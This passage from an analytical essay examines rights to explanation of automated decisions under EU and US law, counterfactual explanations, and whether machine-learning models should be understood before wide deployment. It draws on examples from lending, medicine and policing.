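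In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, it must at least let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law and creates no rights by itself. Wachter and colleagues thought the legislators had deliberately left explanation out of Article 22.

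Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system, which a lender could write before anyone had applied, rather than the reasons for a particular refusal.

### The ruling on a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled most of this dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the company had to explain the assessment, it told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The Vienna court that heard the case found clear signs that this was untrue. The information the company sent CK showed that she had very good credit, but the operator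 had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. To let CK check that this information was genuine, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

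The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Much as advocates of interpretability had argued, the Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation must therefore explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complex.

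The Court did not think a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. A lender could not meet its duty to explain by printing out the 10,601 parameters of its neural network, and probably not by handing over a decision tree with a million questions. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

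Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it was protecting a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases, and the Court ruled that this general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The case is good evidence that people need more than an organisation's own account of how it reached a decision. It gives less support to a ban on opaque models, because a lender that can adequately explain such a model's decisions may keep using it. Enforcing the right to an explanation can also take too long to help someone who needs a loan this month. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice returned the case to Vienna, where judges still had to decide what the company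 must tell her.

The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might hope to avoid it by having an officer sign every refusal. The Court had already made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The decision may still fall outside the rule if an officer gives real weight to other evidence.

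### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created another right, which also applies when a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

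Systems that rate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so Article 86 would cover the lender's model. The high-risk list also includes some systems for law enforcement and the courts. But an account of the system's role need not explain how it reached its output, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR.

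It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right and is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change.

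Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Act, systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 therefore seems to have little practical effect as of December 2026, and a private lender that kept its old model unchanged might avoid it for years.

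### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state their principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors that the system scored. The official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

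The commentary suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 35,000 in income and 1.5 late payments, so they gain 1.4 points for income and lose 0.9 for late payments. The applicant who scored 0 gained 1.2 and lost 1.2, falling short by 0.2 points on income and 0.3 on late payments. The lender would report late payments as the main reason, but it wouldn't have to reveal that one fewer late payment would have been enough.

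A lender can easily calculate how much each input contributed to a decision if the model is additive. In a neural network the inputs interact, so the lender needs another method to divide the result among them, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same decision.

### What would have changed the decision

Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but they did not think that people should go without one. Later in 2017, with Chris Russell, they proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, which name the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The lender doesn't have to open the model to produce one. A program alters the applicant's data, runs the model again, and searches for the nearest case that gets the desired result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell described this as finding the altered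 data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The distance d measures how much the program has changed the data, and λ is a weight that the program raises until the output is close enough to y′.

The applicant with an income of 30,000 and two late payments scores 0 and needs 0.5. With one late payment, they would score 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. With two, the income term would have to reach 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, and 1.7 / 0.4 = 4.25, which means an income of 42,500. The lender can tell them that it would have approved the loan if they had paid late only once, or if they had earned 42,500.

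To say which change is smaller, the lender has to compare a late payment with a sum of money. Wachter and colleagues proposed dividing each change by the amount that the input typically varies between people. If incomes typically differ from the middle value by 10,000 and late payments by one, removing a late payment counts as 1 and earning 12,500 more counts as 1.25, so the lender would tell the applicant about the late payment. If incomes typically differ by 20,000, the same increase in income counts as only about 0.63, and the lender would tell them about income instead, even though the model and the applicant are the same. The lender could report both changes here, but with 40 inputs it would have to choose among many.

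### Whether a counterfactual is enough

A counterfactual works best for an applicant whose record is wrong. The applicant learns which fact matters and what should happen if they correct it. This satisfies both of Lipton's conditions, as long as the lender agrees to run the model again.

When the record is right, a counterfactual is at best advice. Nobody can undo a late payment, and raising an income by 12,500 may take years, by which time the lender may have retrained its model. If the model is opaque, the applicant can't be sure that an income of 45,000 would be enough, even if 42,500 would. A lender can fix this last problem by using a model that guarantees that a higher income always raises the score if nothing else changes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes such models.

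A more serious problem is that a true counterfactual can hide what a person would want to contest. Suppose the lender also subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from that district with an income of 30,000 and one late payment scores 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The lender can truthfully tell them that with no late payments they would have scored 0.7 and got the loan. They would also have scored 0.6 and got the loan if they had lived outside the district, but the lender has little reason to mention it. Anyone who could read the formula would see the penalty.

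The Court of Justice's ruling would help this applicant somewhat, because it requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data an organisation used. The lender would have to say that it used the address, though perhaps not how much the address mattered. Counterfactuals therefore seem to give people most of what they need to dispute the facts, but much less of what they need to dispute the rule. If the moral demand includes a chance to object to the rule, a transparent model meets it better than counterfactuals do.

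### The legal case against explanations

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that explaining a model to the people affected can serve the purposes for which the law requires human decision makers to give reasons. They identify four such purposes and ask whether a machine's explanation could serve each one.

| Purpose | How reasons serve it when a person decides | Their view of a machine's explanation |
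|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | Having to justify a decision makes the person slower and more careful | It has little effect, since a model feels no such pressure |
| Due process | The person affected can prepare a challenge, and a court can review the record | It is often only a clue or an approximation, and hard for a layperson to use |
| Respect for human agency | Reasons treat people as capable of judging for themselves | There is no human decision maker to respect, and it is unclear whether a machine can show respect |
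| Authority | People accept decisions more readily, and officials feel accountable | It can make people accept decisions very effectively |

They worry most about success in the last row. An explanation that serves none of the other purposes but makes people more willing to accept a decision could discourage them from challenging a bad one, especially if it is persuasive but false. They also point out that applicants and lenders have opposed interests. Applicants mostly want an explanation so they can change the result, which gives the lender a reason to be vague or selective, as with the hidden district penalty.

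Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that in some cases a right to explanation could do people more harm than good. They admit they have no alternative to offer, but note that the law doesn't always require decision-makers to give reasons. Jurors, for instance, don't have to explain a verdict, because the need to deliberate with one another restrains their judgement instead.

### How far the objection reaches

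The legal duty to explain a decision falls on the lender, whose staff choose the model's inputs, its target and the cut-off for approval. The claim that explanations can't improve decisions is about their effect on the machine, but they could still affect these choices. If staff know they will have to tell applicants about a penalty for living in a certain district, they have a reason to remove it before anyone applies. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence the people who design and use a model, but they suspect, without offering evidence, that the effect is small. FICO's stated preference for interpretable models suggests the effect may not be small, since the lenders who buy its scores have to give reasons when they refuse credit. But FICO is only one company, and it may have had other motives.

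The objection about due process is stronger, but it mainly concerns methods that approximate a black box with a simpler model or divide its output among the inputs. A counterfactual is a claim about the model itself, and a court or regulator can check it by running the model. A short rule list needs no approximation either. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote Rudin's complaint that an "explanation" is usually a separate model that imitates a black box. Rudin was arguing for interpretable models, so the case against explanations partly supports the case for interpretable models.

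The Court of Justice has since held that the main purpose of an explanation under the GDPR is to help people contest decisions. The ruling doesn't establish that ordinary people can use the explanations they receive, and CK could not, even over several years of legal proceedings.

Human review might answer the concern about agency. The GDPR already lets people ask for it in many cases, and a loan officer who considers an application afresh can give their own reasons, even if nobody understands the model. This may show an applicant more respect than any automated explanation. However, the applicant still has to know what evidence to bring, and an officer who sees only a low score may defer to it. Proper reviews would also cost the lender much of what it saved by automating.

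Regular monitoring can also hold a lender to account. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that it can reveal many small disparities in loan decisions, which explanations of individual cases could miss, without anyone having to understand the model. Monitoring may well protect groups of applicants better than explanations do. But it can't show why the lender refused a particular applicant, so it doesn't satisfy the claim that the argument from rights began with.

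Part of the legal objection also applies to transparent models. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision was right. They add that legal reasons usually state a rule broader than the case. A counterfactual doesn't do this, since an applicant who learns that one fewer late payment would have got them approved can't be sure the same is true of their neighbour. The lender's formula does state a general rule, and the neighbour can use it to work out their own score. It also shows that one late payment lowers an applicant's score as much as a 15,000 drop in income (0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, in tens of thousands), but not why it should. To justify that weight, the lender would need evidence that late payments predict default about that strongly, and an argument that it is fair to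 hold them against people.

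## Why before wide use and not after

A lender could accept every argument so far and still deploy its neural network today, planning to find out later how it makes decisions. Test scores don't measure everything, and inspecting a model can reveal a fault like the asthma rule, but neither point establishes that the inspection must happen before deployment. The argument from rights does, because the lender owes reasons even to its first applicant. But that argument would hold even if the lender only ever had one applicant, so it doesn't depend on wide use.

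The claim that understanding should come before wide use therefore needs its own argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People will sooner or later need to understand the models that make consequential decisions.
2. Once a model is in wide use, its faults do more harm, or become harder to find and correct.
3. The harm that people avoid by waiting is greater than the benefit they lose.
4. So people should understand such models before they use them widely.

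Several separate reasons support the second step, some much stronger than others. Most objections are to the third step. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, later made a version of the same argument about much more capable models.

### More decisions, more errors

Suppose a fault in the lender's model makes it wrongly refuse one applicant in every 1,000. A pilot of 2,000 applications would contain about two of these refusals, with a 14% chance of containing none. If lenders across the country then used the model for 10 million decisions a year, the same fault would wrongly refuse 10,000 people a year. The total would keep growing until someone found and corrected the fault, reaching 30,000 people after three years.

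Wide use of a single model also takes away people's second chances. If one bank misjudges an applicant, they can try another, but this doesn't help if every bank relies on the same score.

Ten thousand errors are much easier to notice than two only if someone finds out that they are errors. A lender discovers its mistake when someone it approved fails to repay, but it normally never discovers that someone it refused would have repaid. Wrongful refusals can therefore multiply without producing any evidence, and reading the model before wide use helps most in such cases.

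Still, wider use increases a model's benefits at the same rate as its harm, which weakens the argument from scale. If loan officers would have wrongly refused three applicants in every 1,000, the faulty model spares 20,000 people a year at 10 million decisions. Careful inspection does become more valuable with scale, because a team that studies a model for two months does the same work whether the model goes on to make 2,000 decisions or 10 million. But scale is no reason to forbid small trials. The lender could move from 2,000 applications to 20,000 and then to 200,000, at each stage approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have refused.

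### Models that are hard to replace

In 2019, an interviewer for Quanta Magazine asked Kim why researchers didn't make systems interpretable from the beginning. Kim replied that organisations, including Google, had built many AI models without considering interpretability and were already using them everywhere for important purposes. Kim said "good luck with that" to anyone hoping to replace a model already in use with an interpretable one.

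Kim therefore worked on methods for models that people can't change. One, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), lets a doctor test whether a cancer model responds to a particular concept, such as fused glands. The doctor supplies perhaps 20 images of fused glands, and TCAV returns a score between 0 and 1 for how much the concept matters to the model's predictions of cancer. TCAV rejects the concept if a random one would have the same effect.

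If such methods work well, they weaken the argument about timing, because people can adopt a model first and study it afterwards. But they only help find faults. A doctor who learns that the model relies on a bluish tint in some images can stop using it on those images, but correcting the model means retraining or replacing it, which Kim expected organisations to resist.

Part of the difficulty lies in the software around a model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that "glue code", which moves data into and out of a general-purpose package, can grow to 95% or more of an established system, with the learning itself taking up the small remainder. Because glue code fits the quirks of one package, it can make trying an alternative impractical.

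The law can add to the problem. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts older systems, which gives their owners a reason not to change them.

All this would entrench a readable model just as firmly as an opaque one. But the owner of a readable model can sometimes correct it without replacing it, as doctors could with the curves in the pneumonia model, and with little effect on the surrounding software. Entrenched models are also not always permanent. FICO changed its scoring model when strangers began paying to be added to other people's credit accounts, even though lenders throughout the United States relied on it. Kim's remark is good evidence that Google found replacement difficult, but it doesn't show how much replacement costs or how often organisations manage it.

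### When a model changes its own data

Lipton had warned that a crime forecast might fail to account for its own effect on where police go. In an invented example, two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each patrol records five crimes in its district. The police happen to send six patrols to the first district and four to the second, so they record 30 crimes in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts that 60% of crime will occur in the first district. The police therefore send eight patrols there and two to the second, and the next month they record 40 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second.

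The two districts have had the same amount of crime throughout, but the first district's share of recorded crime has now risen from 60% to 80%. Anyone who checks the forecast against the new records will conclude that the model correctly picked out that district, and may even think its forecast was too low.

Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They also describe hidden loops, where two systems affect each other through the world. For example, if two investment companies each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model could change that company's bids, which could then change what the other company's model does. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they develop gradually.

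Some feedback loops correct themselves. A hospital that followed the uncorrected pneumonia model would soon have records of asthmatic patients dying at home. A model retrained on those records would predict a higher risk for patients with asthma, but only after those deaths. The police in the example get no such correction, because they record little of what happens where they don't patrol.

This is a strong reason to act early, since records from before the model was in use are the only ones it can't have influenced, and they become less relevant every year. But interpretability is not the main remedy, because someone who read the policing model would find a sensible calculation from the records it had received. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a system's choices or keeping some data free of the model's influence. The police could send a few patrols to places chosen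 at random, which would work equally well with a black box, but they would need to plan this before they began to follow the forecasts everywhere.

### Debts between systems

Software engineers use the term technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. Like borrowing money, taking on this debt can be sensible, but the work keeps growing if nobody does it. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning makes technical debt easy to take on and hard to see, because the problems often come from how systems interact and not from any one program.

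One source of trouble is what they call undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose the lender's model overstates everyone's risk of default by five percentage points. Another team uses its output to set credit limits, and that team's model learns to subtract the five points. When the first team, which may not know the second model exists, fixes the error, the second model keeps subtracting and now understates every risk by five points.

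A similar problem arises when a team adapts an existing model to a slightly different task by training a small correction on top of it. Other teams may then add corrections to that correction. Eventually the organisation can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, note that Doshi-Velez and Kim included avoiding technical debt among the aims that interpretability can serve. Someone who could read the second team's model might notice the odd subtraction. But the same accident could happen with two linear models, and the remedies that Sculley and colleagues propose are mostly ordinary engineering. These remedies don't require anyone to follow a model's reasoning: restricting access to a model's output, keeping a fixed copy of any signal that other systems rely on, and regularly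 removing inputs one at a time to see which are still needed.

Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, extended the debt metaphor from software to knowledge. In an essay quoted in the center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he argued that people take on intellectual debt when they accept a machine's answers without independently looking for the theory behind them. Intellectual debt has a long history in medicine. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it worked until 1995.

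Zittrain also worried about what happens when many unexplained systems interact. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so nobody could test them all in advance. In one of Zittrain's examples, two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 reset their prices for a used biology book each day, one to 99.83% of the other's price and the other to 127.059% of the first's. Together, the rules raised the price by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $50 book would cost more than $1.7 million after 44 rounds, and the cheapest copy did reach about that price.

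Neither pricing rule was opaque, so this case is poor evidence that interactions go wrong because people can't understand the systems involved. It does suggest that understandable systems make a failure easier to explain afterwards. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both rules by watching the prices for a few days, which would have been much harder if each seller had used a neural network.

Zittrain thought it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and did not conclude that people should wait for explanations. Zittrain recommended keeping track of where society relies on unexplained answers, and depositing otherwise hidden data and algorithms with researchers once they reach a certain level of public use. This would make it easier to find explanations where the lack of them is most dangerous, but much of the work of understanding a model would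 begin only after it had become important.

### Whether society would drop AI

Kim also saw a need to hurry because people were still deciding whether AI was good for them. Without progress on interpretability, Kim thought, "we might just drop it". Asked if this was realistic, Kim pointed to expert systems, which had been cheaper than human operators for certain tasks in the 1980s but which, according to Kim, nobody used any more. Their decline was followed by an "AI winter", a period when interest in the field collapsed. Kim conceded that another rejection seemed unlikely in 2019, given the hype and money in AI, but thought it possible in the long run, perhaps out of fear or for lack of evidence.

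Expert systems show that people can drop a useful technology, but they are an awkward example here. MYCIN could show a doctor the rule it was applying and the facts behind it, which is more than most neural networks could do forty years later. People must therefore have abandoned expert systems for some reason other than a lack of explanations, and explanations are evidently not enough to keep a system in use.

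The organisers of the 2017 ICML workshop worried more narrowly that doctors, judges and executives might not adopt predictions from black boxes. This is more plausible than a general rejection of AI, because a hospital can refuse one diagnostic model while its office staff go on using AI for letters. It's also compatible with a good deal of adoption elsewhere.

### Too early to know, too late to change

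The case for acting early faces a well-known difficulty. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the pollution. By the time they could measure it, decades later, change was slow and expensive.

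Although the second half of the dilemma supports the advocates of interpretability, the first half counts against them, because they wanted to shape the technology before they could agree on what "interpretable" meant. If a law in 2016 had required interpretable models, each lender could have picked whichever meaning suited it.

Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he instead preferred decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and is quick and cheap to fix. An additive model with editable curves does well by this standard. So does a black box that the lender uses for a tenth of its applications, while experienced loan officers handle the rest and could take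 over again. Interpretability is therefore one way to keep a decision correctable, and other ways might cost the lender less.

Croy objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can't predict the mistakes can't tell how much to spend on it, since they might turn out to be rare or trivial. He proposed that when people know very little, they should develop several kinds of technology and make sure some are easy to correct. He also thought that ignorance is usually partial. Nobody could forecast the effects of the car in 1908, but people could say quite a lot about those of the electric car in 1990.

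The history of regulation since 1980 mostly supports Croy on this last point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that the dilemma is real but has not prevented industrial countries from controlling many environmental and safety risks. They have done best where how a technology causes harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new. A new engine, for example, still produces exhaust gases that chemists understand. Rules often lagged behind, as they did with cars, but they caught up. The article adds that this counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

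Much the same could be said of learned models. Wrongful refusals of credit and missed diagnoses are old problems, and laws against unfair lending existed long before lenders used neural networks. Loops between several models are less familiar. The article also places AI among the hardest technologies to regulate because the term covers many activities with different risks, so a rule aimed at "AI" can easily cover too much or too little. This favours rules for particular uses, such as lending, over a general requirement that people understand AI before adopting it.

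### What waiting costs

Delay can also kill people. Imagine an opaque model that would save 1,000 hospital patients a year, leaving aside any hidden fault. There is a 20% chance that it has a fault that would kill 2,000 patients a year, and doctors would need three years of use to notice and fix it. Using the model immediately would cause an expected 0.2 × 2,000 × 3 = 1,200 deaths from the fault. Studying it for a year first would lead to 1,000 deaths that the model would have prevented.

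If the study were certain to find any fault, waiting would save 200 lives on balance. If it had only a 50% chance of finding one, waiting would prevent 600 expected deaths but cause 1,000. If doctors would notice and fix the fault after one year of use instead of three, starting immediately would lead to only 400 expected deaths, and even a perfect study would not justify the wait.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the third step of the argument depends on how often people find faults by studying a model and how long the same faults would last in use. Someone who wants to wait has to know both roughly, and the advocates of interpretability measured neither. A hospital can improve its chances of a good outcome by using the model on a small share of patients during the study, or by studying it while the old procedure is still being phased out.

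A feared technology can also be safer than the familiar one it would replace. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the Chernobyl nuclear accident with American coal power. The accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while American coal power caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Yet few people demanded that power companies stop burning coal until they had studied it properly. By the same reasoning, a hospital that delays using a model should ask how many patients its present methods are failing.

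### Steam engines and alchemy

In December 2017, the machine learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a test-of-time award at the NIPS conference for one of their papers. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi complained that machine learning had become "alchemy". As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* recounts, he granted that alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi wanted systems that govern health care and influence elections to rest on rigorous, verifiable knowledge.

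Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine thermodynamics, and the aeroplane aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not take up a complex one until it has practical importance. He also thought that demanding theory first had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge, although the networks worked well in practice.

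The steam engine is a less reassuring example than LeCun made it sound. Years before this dispute, Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* acknowledged that inventions often get ahead of the science behind them, but added that accidents always increased until the science caught up. High-pressure steam engines transformed industry in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers frequently exploded. Engineers soon learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but not about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety devices, which failed because nobody understood what the devices were meant to control. Accident rates fell rapidly only after the middle of the century, when engineers understood how boilers generated steam.

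LeCun and Leveson can both be right, since LeCun describes the order in which people discover things and Leveson describes the harm that can result from it. Neither shows that people should have kept steam engines out of factories until they had a theory of boilers. If LeCun is right about what attracts theorists, such a ban might have delayed the theory too. But Leveson's example shows that using a machine before understanding it can lead to decades of deaths, and that people may understand most of the machine but not the part that causes those deaths.

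The alchemy dispute was also mainly about methods, such as why a training procedure works, which is close to what Lipton called algorithmic transparency. A hospital that needs to know whether its model treats asthma as protective can find out without a general theory of deep learning. LeCun's history is therefore a good argument against forbidding research on methods we can't yet explain, but it has much less bearing on whether a hospital should inspect a particular model before relying on it. Rahimi's demands were also modest. A few hours after LeCun's reply, he said the rigour he wanted consisted of simple experiments and simple theorems.

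### Adoption went ahead anyway

People did not wait for machine learning to become interpretable before using it for important work. For their 2020 study, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Some had built models that millions of people used every day or that supported decisions where lives were at stake. Their work included evaluating business loans, predicting deaths in hospital and running power grids, and one oversaw more than 50 models. The researchers had looked for people with experience of interpretability problems, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such models were, but machine learning had already reached the fields that most worried its critics.

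Use has since become much broader. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that worldwide AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2026.

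Kim's forecast has not come true so far, though it was about the long run. The workshop organisers' forecast is harder to judge. The Census question covers AI "in any business function", so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as a hospital that uses a model to choose treatments. The figures also don't separate opaque models from readable ones. Opacity has not kept businesses in general away from AI, but it probably still has some effect in American consumer lending, where the law requires specific reasons for a refusal and FICO has given interpretability as a reason for its choice of model.

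There is also less evidence that unexamined models have caused disasters than the warnings suggest. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Zittrain describes a faulty software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 that left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. Both failures involved ordinary software, not a model that had learned something nobody noticed. They show how dangerous it is to depend on systems that nobody fully understands, but they are not evidence that learned models are worse. But some of the harm that advocates feared, such as wrongful refusals of credit, would leave few traces even if it were common.

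The fear that society would reject AI is now the weakest reason to put interpretability first. The points about feedback and technical debt have held up better, but they are mostly reasons for clean data and careful engineering. The remaining reason is that a widely used model affects many people and is hard to replace, which matters most where errors are hard to see or impossible to undo. A lender that refuses thousands of people has good reason to inspect its model before expanding its use, because it will not otherwise learn about most of its mistakes. Where errors show up quickly and can be reversed, limited use may be one of the better ways to learn what a model gets wrong.

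## The objection that testing is enough

If limited use can show what a model gets wrong, one can reasonably ask why anyone needs to understand how it works. A hospital wants fewer patients to die, and a lender wants its borrowers to repay. A well-run trial measures those outcomes directly, whereas an explanation is at best indirect evidence about them. A model can do badly despite having a sensible explanation, or do well for reasons nobody can follow. On this view, people should demand better trials, and interpretability matters only when it improves the outcomes.

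The argument for interpretability began with the gap between test scores and people's real aims, but a trial can measure those aims, for instance by counting deaths among patients sent home on a model's advice. Someone can therefore agree that scores on old records are inadequate and conclude only that people need better tests. This objection is harder to answer than a simple defence of test scores.

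### The debate in Long Beach

At the NIPS symposium on 7 December 2017, researchers debated whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it is, and LeCun argued that it isn't. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists only these three. The GitHub user hindupuravinash (2017), in *NIPS 2017*, a collection of recordings and slides from the conference, adds a fourth, the machine learning researcher Kilian Weinberger, who was presumably on LeCun's side. (David Weinberger, a writer who opposed mandatory explanations in 2018, is a different person.)

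LeCun compared models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers test new drugs in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly succeeding. In LeCun's view, testing is what matters in the end, and he preferred good predictions to good interpretability.

Caruana replied with the asthma rule from the pneumonia project. Tests can have faults too, and Caruana thought people would notice those faults only if they could interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that people must test carefully.

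The two examples involve different kinds of test. In a clinical trial, doctors give patients a treatment and see what happens. The pneumonia models had only been scored on old records, so nobody had acted on their predictions. Some kinds of test would have been much more likely than others to expose the asthma fault:

| Test | What people do | Would it expose the asthma fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back records | Score the model on past patients from the same hospitals | No, because those patients also received the extra care |
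| Records from elsewhere | Score it on past patients from other hospitals | Only if some of those hospitals did not give the extra care |
| Silent trial | Run it on new patients without showing doctors the predictions | No, because doctors go on giving the extra care |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which low-risk patients go home | Probably, if enough asthmatic patients take part |
| Monitoring in use | Track what happens to the patients sent home | Yes, but only after some of them have died |

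LeCun's comparison therefore sets a demanding standard for testing. A hospital or lender that has only scored its model on records held back from training hasn't tested it the way drug companies test drugs, so the history of aspirin does little to justify relying on the model.

### When the test shares the flaw

Caruana (2017) wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to make the team confident in the neural network, and that the problem was in the data, not the machine learning. A million more records from the same hospitals would only have made the asthma pattern look more certain.

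*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a similar fault in an image classifier. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. The classifier had learned to recognise horses partly from a line of text naming the source of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the text helped the classifier on the test as well. The researchers found the problem by marking the parts of each picture that contributed most to the classifier's output. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

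They argue that faults like this often go unnoticed unless people interpret the model. The example suggests that this can happen, but one case doesn't show how many faults ordinary testing would miss. Testing the model on horse pictures from another collection would probably have revealed a problem, but not its cause. The final step, pasting the text onto a car, was also a test, but nobody would have thought to try it without the explanation.

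Sometimes testing finds the fault and interpretability helps to repair it. The blog post *Deep Learning and the Demand for Interpretability* describes a system for spotting fires on industrial surveillance video that raised the alarm when someone walked past in clothes with the colours and texture of fire. The developer had designed a small number of inputs by hand, and so could see why the clothes set it off and add inputs for the way flames flicker. With an opaque network, the developer could still have retrained it on more pictures of people in orange clothes, but would have had to guess what it was responding to.

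### What a trial would have cost

A randomised trial might have exposed the danger to asthmatic patients. In the invented hospital from the pneumonia example, the model classifies 5,000 patients as low-risk, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Of the 5,000, 2.6% die when treated in hospital, but 6.6% would die at home because the asthmatic patients' risk of death would rise from 5% to 25%.

Suppose the hospital randomly chooses which low-risk patients to send home. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 430 patients in each group. About 86 of the 430 patients sent home would have asthma, and about 17 of those 86 would die because they were sent home.

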